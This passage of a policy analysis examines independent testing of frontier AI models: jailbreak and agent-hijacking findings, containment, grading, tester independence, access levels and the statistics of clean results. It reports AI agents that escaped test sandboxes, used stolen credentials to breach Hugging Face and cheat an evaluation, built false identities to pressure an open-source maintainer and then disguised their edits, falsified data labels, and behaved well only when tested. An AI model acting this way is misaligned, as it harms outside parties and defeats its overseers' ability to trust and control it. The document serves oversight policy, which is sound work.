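The government institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 gives a better idea of what outsiders find and how quickly companies respond. In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI says CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's own engineers thought so. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, the attacker could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI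 says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was slower and broader. It began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. Some flaws needed changes to the product, others needed better enforcement of existing policies, and some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many automatic warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

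The two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the kinds of attack that worked: hidden instructions, ciphers, harmful text broken into innocent-looking fragments, and a program that automatically improved weak attacks. Anthropic patched some of these flaws individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper weakness, and the company restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness. The paper gives no repair times.

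Shorter tests can still be useful. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, but also raised a concern that a count of successful attacks would not have shown. FAR.AI warned that the product relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, so little else would stop an attacker who defeated it.

Nearly all the detail about the 2025 work comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave AISI in-depth access, but adds no findings. The evidence that outside testers find serious flaws is strong, because companies have little reason to invent flaws that embarrass them. The evidence on repair times is weaker, because a company can publicise its quick repairs and leave out the slow ones.

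### Keeping the test contained

Persuading a chatbot to describe a poison harms no one if the answer stays private. Capability and conduct tests are riskier because testers give the model tools, remove its filters and ask it to break into computer systems. In 2026, models in such tests repeatedly reached real computers.

In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's models were working on a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym in a research environment with no direct route to the internet. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the evaluation. According to OpenAI, the models used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's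 servers and obtain secret information they could use to cheat.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to defend itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems handle almost all initial security alerts, and that models search the company's network for paths an attacker could take. OpenAI is also connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses.

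Irregular, the security company, made a simpler mistake. It told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment and they did. The fictional company they were supposed to attack happened to share its name with a real web address. A model attacked the real site through a basic weakness, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and found and used login details there. OpenAI (2026) adds that Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and began writing a guide to containment for other testers. OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests, and how testers monitor a run and decide when to stop it.

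On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It began an in-depth analysis, planned an independent review with METR, and later published an account of some of the changes it had made.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agents' full ability. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

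In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

These figures do not mean that agents misbehave in 8% of tests. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task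 properly.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no system for monitoring the evaluation live, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also noted. AISI has since begun adding live monitoring that can block actions, tighter network controls, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Anyone who wants internet access for a test must now justify it.

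There are good reasons to require containment in the rule itself rather than leave it to the testers' judgement. The people who bear the risk, such as the maintainer of that open-source project, never agreed to take part. A six-monthly rule would also multiply the tests run with safeguards off and spread them across organisations with less experience than AISI, which itself failed to foresee the problem. A state that compels a company to hand over an unprotected model for testing should take some responsibility for where the model goes.

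Poor containment also spoils the results. If a model steals the answers, the theft is a useful finding, but the score no longer measures what the testers meant to measure.

The main argument against strict containment is that it makes tests less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, and a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. Testers can restore much of the realism by putting copies of the usual tools inside the sealed network and allowing connections only to a short list of outside addresses. If that is not enough, they can ask the regulator to grant an exception for a particular test.

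A short containment clause could require testers to block outside connections unless they have a written reason to allow them, and to check before each run that the block works and that no fictional target shares a real organisation's name. Testers would also tell the agent which systems are off limits. This helps, but the block has to work even if the agent ignores the instruction. Somebody would watch every run live and be able to stop it, and the testers would warn affected outsiders at once if something got through.

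### Grading the findings

After the run, someone has to decide which results matter. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not show whether a forbidden answer is accurate or usable by a novice, so in biology a grader with laboratory experience has to read the answer.

Severity is harder to judge, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

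Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the attack got past Fable 5's safeguards but gave the attacker nothing that other models couldn't provide. The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging whether that made the finding harmless.

Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says it has also published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to stop, which gives testers a definite standard to grade against.

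These are sensible criteria, but a score can go out of date because it depends on a comparison with existing tools. SecurityBrief UK describes the draft's example, a notorious software flaw called Log4Shell. A model that found the flaw before it became public would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today wouldn't help them because ordinary scanning programs can find it too. A grader therefore has to record the date of the comparison and the tools it included.

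Who applies the scale also matters. Anthropic proposed its criteria while defending its own product, and a company can nearly always find some weaker tool that does part of the same job. Under the specimen rule, the independent evaluators would assign the grade. The company could object in writing, and the regulator would receive the objection with the report.

### Repair, retest and publication

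Known repair times vary too much for a single deadline to suit them all. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day. Anthropic needed about two weeks to review the Amazon finding and train a new classifier for Fable 5. Restructuring a whole set of safeguards, as Anthropic did after the 2025 tests, presumably takes longer.

A company has reasons to choose a late deadline for fixing a flaw, since repairs cost money and often make the product more annoying to use. The regulator is better placed to set the deadline, based on the severity of the finding and after hearing from both sides. For a serious flaw, it could require a stopgap within days, such as turning off a feature or restricting who can use it, and allow more time for the lasting repair. The 14 days in the FRONTIER Act are for responding to recommendations, not for fixing the problem.

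The Fable 5 case shows that a deadline is blunt when the only way to enforce it is to withdraw the model. Anthropic had a strong incentive to work quickly, because it couldn't sell the model until the controls were lifted on 30 June. But if the company was right about the flaw's severity, its customers lost access for almost three weeks over something that posed little danger.

Testers should begin the retest with the attack that worked. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique, and an attacker who finds it blocked will try a variation. Testers therefore need to try variations too, and to repeat the attack on every other product that contains the same model.

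They also need to send the repaired system ordinary, harmless requests, because a company could pass any safeguard test by blocking everything, and most repairs make the system block a little more. Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and The Decoder reported the same problem. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, as an independent retest should. Anthropic says CAISI considered both extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures from the tests.

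Successful attacks are worth keeping after the company fixes the flaws they exploited. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found to measure improvements in its monitoring. Testers could also run the saved attacks against each later version of a model, to catch old flaws that return when the company changes something else.

If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, cheaply remove the refusals and switch off any filters. AISI's trends report notes that the developer can't then patch a weakness, because it no longer hosts the model. Testing such a model after release can warn the public but can't lead to a fix in the copies already in circulation, so testing before publication matters most.

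Publishing test results informs the public but can also help attackers. Testers can avoid most of this problem by publishing what they found and withholding the details needed to repeat the attacks. The public summary can include the model and its version, the imagined attacker, the hours spent, the class and severity of each successful attack, and the outcome of the retest. The exact prompts, the attack code, the dangerous answers and the secret test questions should go only to the company and the regulator. AISI already works roughly this way. It published the 10-minute and seven-hour figures without naming the two systems or describing the attacks. Because it left out the names, customers could not tell which product was weaker.

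Other developers need more detail about a finding than the public does, because an attack that works on one model may work on theirs. Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5 handles this fairly well. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks, and most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure schemes.

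Agreeing the timing of the public summary with the company gives the company a chance to delay it. A testing rule could prevent this by setting a deadline. If the company had not fixed the flaw by then, the testers would leave out the class of attack and publish the rest, including the fact that the flaw was still unfixed.

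## Who counts as independent and what access testers need

Testers who follow every step of a good procedure can still produce a misleading report if they go easy on the company that hires them or have too little access to the model to find its worst flaws. A testing rule therefore has to specify who the testers answer to and what access the company must give them.

### The ties that matter

The EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines an independent external evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. To apply that standard, a regulator would need to ask who appoints the tester, who pays, and whether the pay depends on the result. It would also need to ask what other business the tester does with the company, what ties the tester's staff have to the company, and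 who decides what gets published.

Pay that depends on the result is the easiest problem to spot. A bonus for a clean report is plainly unacceptable. A bounty for every flaw is also a problem because it rewards testers for inflating trivial findings. A flat fee for an agreed number of hours avoids both problems.

Appointment is harder, because a company can punish a harsh report by not hiring the tester again. Suppose a company normally renews its tester's contract 90% of the time, so the tester can expect an average of nine more rounds of fees. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, and later renewals return to 90%, the tester can expect only five. The report costs the tester four rounds' fees on average, even though no contract linked pay to findings. Under a six-monthly rule, the tester would face this pressure at each renewal, twice a year.

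A tester's other business with an AI company can affect its independence more than the testing fee does. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about testers who own shares in an AI company. Many people with the right skills used to work for one, and former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. Others may hope to work for one later.

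A complete ban on such ties would exclude many of the best testers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A more practical rule would bar testers from holding shares in a company they test, make them wait a year or two before taking a job there, and require them to disclose friendships and past employment there.

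The last condition is control over publication. The Code lets outside evaluators keep control of their findings, but only as far as "existing confidentiality" obligations allow. A company could therefore restrict publication by having the evaluators sign a broad secrecy agreement before they start. The specimen rule closes this gap if it overrides any contract that stops testers from reporting to the regulator.

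### Hard cases

The UK and US government institutes take no fees from the companies they test. They can also contribute knowledge that private testers lack. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that government institutes have access to national security information that AI companies don't. But both have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic by voluntary agreement, so a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next. The institutes therefore meet the condition on pay but not the one on appointment. A law requiring companies to admit them would solve that problem.

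Governments also have their own interests, which can change. They buy AI systems and want AI companies to invest. In 2025, the US center's mandate shifted towards national security, including weaknesses in foreign adversaries' AI systems, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. A government institute can be independent of the developers and still neglect a risk because ministers care about something else.

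METR, a nonprofit, relies on free use of AI companies' models. It has said that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. It has also told readers of its reports that its office building hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy.

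METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, which helps readers judge its findings. But free access is still a benefit that a company can withdraw. If the law gave qualified testers a right to that access, companies could no longer take it away. The personal relationships would remain, so METR would have to keep some staff off some evaluations.

A paid contractor may be more independent than a nonprofit that relies on favours from the company, depending on the contract. If a public body chooses the contractor, pays it a flat fee and decides whether to rehire it, the company has little influence over the testers. If the company does all three, a clause saying that payment does not depend on the result offers weak protection.

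Independence is hardest to judge when evaluators work inside the company. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They can see far more than a visiting team, including problems that arise between formal tests. However, NPR found that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

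Accenture might still meet the Code's definition, because a firm that large may not depend on Anthropic financially even if it earns money from promoting Anthropic's products. A stricter definition would exclude any tester that sells, promotes or installs the product it tests. Accenture's evaluators could still do useful work under that definition, but it would not count as the independent round.

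### Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether these ties change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there with high potential to pollute had to submit regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

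The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them under the new arrangement and left the rest with the old one. Under the new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
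- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

The repeat measurements also showed that 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. Under the old arrangement, auditors chosen by the plants had reported that only 7% did. Many of their reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers so that plants would pass.

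Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant they audited did not pay them. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. The drop came mainly from the worst polluters.

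The most important finding for AI is that the honesty of the Gujarat auditors who worked under both arrangements depended heavily on who hired them. A regulator should therefore not rely on testers' character alone, even though defenders of the present system can fairly say that many AI testers are serious people who care about safety.

The trial is much less useful for deciding which reform to copy. The researchers introduced random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat measurements together, so the main comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. A legislator who adopted only the central fund might get a much smaller effect.

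The repeat checks would also be less effective for AI testing than for pollution measurement. Two honest technicians who sample the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar readings, but two honest teams that attack the same model may find completely different flaws. If the second team finds a flaw that the first missed, the first may have been lazy, or the second may have been lucky. The second team could catch a tester who misreports an attack by running the attack again, but it would be much harder to catch one who never tried very hard.

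That second kind of failure is probably the bigger danger in AI. The auditors in Gujarat falsified a number they were supposed to measure. An AI tester that wants to please a company can instead accept a narrow scope, spend its hours on attacks the company already blocks, and truthfully report that it found little. To detect this, the checkers would need the full record of what the testers tried, and would have to judge whether a competent attacker would have tried something else.

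### Who should appoint and pay AI testers

At present, developers largely decide for themselves when to use outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says its member companies use outside assessment "where appropriate". It says this assessment can confirm the companies' own results, add independent methods and supply expertise they lack. These are real benefits, but a company can still choose not to use outside testers.

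Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading AI company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. On their 2025 figures, that is roughly $10 million for a company spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set the qualifications assessors need.

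The sums look large enough to fund testing every six months, at least while few models are covered. If five companies paid an average of $30 million a year, the fund would receive $150 million a year. Split across 30 rounds, that is $5 million each, enough to pay a large team for several months.

Koivula and Tlaie add two protections that resemble those in ordinary financial auditing. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the UK must. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The drawback of rotation is that a new team must spend time learning how the company's systems work. Replacing half the team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge.

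The plan's weakness is that it initially relies on the companies' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first funding. If contributions stay voluntary, the companies could collectively reduce them after a year of embarrassing reports. A compulsory levy, collected by the regulator, would have the same advantages without giving companies that power.

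The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes other proposals for organising the appointment of testers: competing licensed organisations, a single independent or semi-independent testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and evaluators embedded in companies. The FRONTIER Act takes the first approach. Its licences should keep out incompetent testers, but each company could still choose the most lenient licence holder.

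A simple change to that design, based on the example of Gujarat, would be to have the official who licenses the organisations also assign them. For each risk, the official could draw at random from the qualified organisations that have no conflict of interest. The draw should be limited to qualified organisations because a team that is excellent at network attacks may know nothing about virology. Where only one organisation qualifies, a draw would serve no purpose, so a government institute could carry out or supervise the test.

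Even a well-chosen tester can do little under a poorly drafted rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### What each level of access reveals

An independent tester who can only type questions into a public chatbot will learn much less than the company's own staff. Hurel and colleagues divide access into three broad levels. With black-box access, testers send inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, they also get some internal information and may be able to retrain the model. With white-box access, they can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the company's internal findings. Asking what each kind of access lets a tester conclude is more useful to a drafter than these broad levels.

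| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A particular attack works on the product | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Version without safeguards | What an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat, and whether the model is holding back |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote about deceiving the user, cheating or being tested | Whether that text reflects how it reached its answer |
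| Internal activations | Whether internal patterns linked to deception or test recognition are present | Whether the testers have interpreted the patterns correctly |
| Weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and which inputs an automatic search finds to break it | Behaviour that no retraining or search has brought out |

Testers can prove that a product has a flaw using only its public interface. If the chatbot on sale gives them a working recipe for a nerve agent, its safeguards have failed. But if the chatbot refuses, the testers don't know whether it could have given a correct recipe. They also may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter, so they can't say how many barriers an attacker would have to defeat.

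Testing a version without safeguards shows what the system can do, and therefore how much depends on the safeguards and how many hours testers should spend attacking them.

Reasoning traces are the text that many models produce as they work through a problem before answering. Ordinary users often see only a summary. The full text can show whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill, misread the instructions, or deliberately did badly, which testers can't tell from the answer alone. The traces are imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

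Testers can measure rare behaviour in fewer attempts if they see the model's raw scores for each possible next word or word fragment. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning a forbidden answer to a certain request. A tester who sees only finished answers would need about 69,000 attempts to have an even chance of observing this at least once, while one who sees the scores can work out the probability on the first attempt. This works best for the opening words of an answer, because the probability of a long answer depends on the scores at every step.

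Activations are the numbers a model's network computes as it processes an input. Testers can train a small program to recognise patterns in them, such as one that appears when the model is stating something false. They can then suppress the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. This method is useful because it doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) criticises current outside testing for relying mostly on asking a machine whether it is safe.

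With the weights, testers can do all of the above and also compute exactly how a small change to an input would affect the output. A program can use that information to search for wordings that defeat the model, much faster than a person could by guessing. Testers with the weights can also check that the model under test is the one on sale, while those who work only through an interface have to take the company's word for it.

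The best direct test of a closed product's safeguards is a patient attack through the public interface, because that is the only access a criminal has. Deeper access matters most for capability tests and for conduct tests, where a model might behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo has an obvious interest in getting more access, but its reasoning is sound, because good behaviour during a test that a model can recognise is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

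### The EU Code's terms

Under the Code, evaluation teams, including outside ones, should get adequate access to do their work. Where appropriate, this includes activations, raw scores, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also get relevant information about the training data, the model's standing instructions and earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering help to run long tests and repeat them.

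The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Those four weeks have to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors in them, running them and analysing the results, so testers can spend only part of the time attacking the system.

The Code also bars companies from undermining outside evaluations by storing or analysing testers' inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise, a company could watch the attacks and block those exact wordings before the testers finished, without fixing the underlying weakness. It could also train its next model on the secret questions, which would make the next round's score meaningless.

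Evaluators who examine released models as part of the company's monitoring get further protection. The company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing their findings. In return, they must avoid disrupting the service or deliberately misusing private data, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. A company can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

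Under these terms, the company selects the evaluator and makes the first decision about what access is "adequate" or "appropriate". It must explain its choice of evaluator in its Model Report and describe the access it gave, or have the evaluators describe their access directly to the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore notice when a company repeatedly picks lenient testers or gives them too little access, but only after the testing is done.

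### What testers have received

Outside testers often report getting much less time than the Code suggests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, describes 20 business days as often necessary.

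Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. He expected the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which leaves evaluators to accept the terms on offer or go without access.

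Access varies as much as time does. AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 lasted for months, and AISI had access to the reasoning of the company's monitoring models. But Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. They also cite a September 2025 British government paper, which said that evaluators struggled to get the information they needed because companies worried about trade secrets, security and privacy, and had no established way of sharing it.

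This evidence comes from a few testers who chose to speak or publish, so it can't establish a typical figure. But it shows that a well-known developer gave an outside team four days to assess a leading model for one of the gravest risks. It also shows the value of AEF-1, under which testers answer standard questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Without SecureBio's disclosure, readers might have assumed it had as much time as it wanted.

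A six-monthly rule could ease the shortage of time, because a company has less reason to hurry a scheduled round of testing when the model is already on sale. Before a launch, every extra day of testing delays the company's revenue. The company would still have reasons to limit testers' access, the strongest being security.

### The security cost of wider access

Every outsider with access to a model is another person whom a thief can trick, bribe or hack. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions. Someone published the complete model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network, and nobody could recall the copies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack post, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026 in which unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release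 began.

Both cases show how a company can lose control of a model through people it trusts, but neither proves that testing is too dangerous. Meta distributed its model without adequate controls, and the contractor in the Anthropic case was not necessarily a tester.

The RUSI report is the most detailed public attempt to describe this cost. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and held three workshops in late 2025. They identified seven kinds of security risk:

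- theft of the model
- theft of enough knowledge to rebuild it
- tampering with the model
- defeat of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- theft of a tester's login details
- access that continues after the work ends

They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. Permission to change a model's internals was the most dangerous, with high ratings for tampering, defeating safeguards and access that persists after the work ends. Permission to read the internals received high ratings for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary questioning of a model carried less risk overall, but still received a high rating for defeating safeguards, which is what adversarial testers try to do.

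A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and an attacker without it would find the harm much harder to cause. It doesn't mean the harm is likely. The researchers call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are theoretical. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in stressing the dangers of outside access, although the report argues for more testing. The report also leaves out openly published models and access by government regulators. The specimen rule would send attack code and dangerous answers to a regulator, so the regulator would need strong security.

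Capability testers often need to retrain a model to remove its refusals, which requires permission to change its internals. This makes one of the most useful kinds of access also among the riskiest. But testers can work on a separate copy that the company deletes afterwards, so their changes cannot corrupt the model on sale. The remaining danger is theft, which is serious because a copy with no refusals would be more useful to a criminal than the original.

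RUSI's proposed controls deal with much of this danger by having testers work in a protected computing environment, where the company keeps the weights and from which nobody can export files. Testers would retrain the model and examine its internals there, and leave with their results. The company would give each tester only the access their test needs. Logins would require a physical security key and expire automatically when the work ends.

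Companies and testers would share responsibility for vetting staff, training them in security, deleting data and reporting any breach. Each evaluator would have its own security assessed before receiving access. Testers who found a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours, and the contract would protect researchers who acted in good faith. UK AISI, whose own tests had reached real computers in July, published an update on its security changes on 1 October 2026, according to its blog. Smaller organisations would find this security work harder to afford, so the fund that pays for testing should pay for it too.

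RUSI recommends logging testers' sessions and reviewing them for suspicious patterns of questions, in order to catch thieves. This conflicts with the EU Code, which protects the test by forbidding companies to store or analyse those sessions without the testers' permission. A company could use RUSI's recommendation as an excuse to evade the Code's rule, and a tester who needs access quickly may feel unable to refuse permission.

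If different people hold different records, the company can watch for theft without reading the testers' exchanges with the system. Its security staff could see who logged in, from where, and how much data left the protected environment, which is most of what they need to detect a theft. The testers' questions and the system's answers could go into an encrypted log that neither the company's developers nor its security staff can open. If an alarm went off, the regulator could let an outside investigator read the relevant part.

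## What a clean test result shows

Even with good access, independent testers may find nothing in a round that meets the threshold they agreed in advance. The company will want to say that its model is safe. The strength of the evidence for that claim depends on how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were, and whether the model behaved as it would with a real user.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

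Suppose testers try 300 times to get a forbidden answer and fail every time. The true success rate could be zero, or too low to show up in that many attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p can be before a clean run becomes less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

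If all 300 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. The real rate may be far lower, but the testers cannot confidently rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 successes in a million similar attempts after release. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million attempts without a success.

The 3/n shortcut is slightly too high when there are very few attempts, but even by the exact calculation, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 26%. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, there was about a 35% chance that another ten attempts would all fail, and the testers would then have reported that the model never completed the attack.

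Rare misconduct is just as easy to miss. In an Apollo Research test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A team with time for only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 runs were enough to reveal the problem, since it falsified labels in 36 of them.

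### Why attackers beat the average attempt

The 3/n bound assumes independent, identical attempts, whereas real attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. Testers can also overstate n by counting 300 rewordings of the same trick as 300 independent attempts, when the rewordings mostly test that one trick.

An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. An average success rate of 1% across 100 prompts could mean that each prompt works one time in 100, or that one prompt works every time and the other 99 never do. The second case is worse, because an attacker who finds that prompt can use it as often as they like and post it online.

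*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from failed attempts to get a harmful answer. For each prompt, the researchers measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it refused when they tried. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare. As the number of prompts grows, the highest score rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of that number. By fitting a line to the ten highest scores from 1,000 prompts and extending it, they can estimate how likely the worst of 100,000 prompts is to produce a harmful answer.

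The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, so if they forecast 1%, the true value could easily be 0.1% or 10%. In their main test of the method, across several sample sizes, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers do not adapt. In the misuse experiments, an AI model wrote all the prompts from simple instructions. The forecast does not cover an attacker who invents a new cipher. The method improves on counting refusals, and testers with access to a model's raw scores can apply it with little extra work, but it only forecasts the results of more attempts of the kinds they have already thought of.

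### A weak tester and a safe model

A clean test result can mean that the model is safe, or that the testers lacked the skill to draw out a dangerous ability it has. Testers call this failure under-elicitation. It can happen when they give the model too little computing power, set up its tools badly, or mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Astra's scores on a test of practical laboratory knowledge show how much refusals can affect a result. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, well below the expert baseline of 80%, but it declined to answer many of the others fully. When OpenAI counted every such response as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability presumably lies between 63% and 90%, and a tester who reported only the lower score would have placed it below the experts. OpenAI treats its capability results in general as a lower bound, since more training,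 better tools or longer runs could raise them.

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code deals with under-elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk. If the imagined attacker is a criminal group that can retrain a model and run it for weeks, the testers must be able to do that too. They must also give the model the tools it will have in actual products.

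This is the right standard, but it is hard to verify because nobody outside a hostile intelligence agency knows exactly how well it can elicit a model's abilities. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. In a 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported some of their elicitation methods, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no mention of any that it could find. Those five may have done the work without publishing it, but readers can't give much weight to a clean result without knowing how hard the testers tried.

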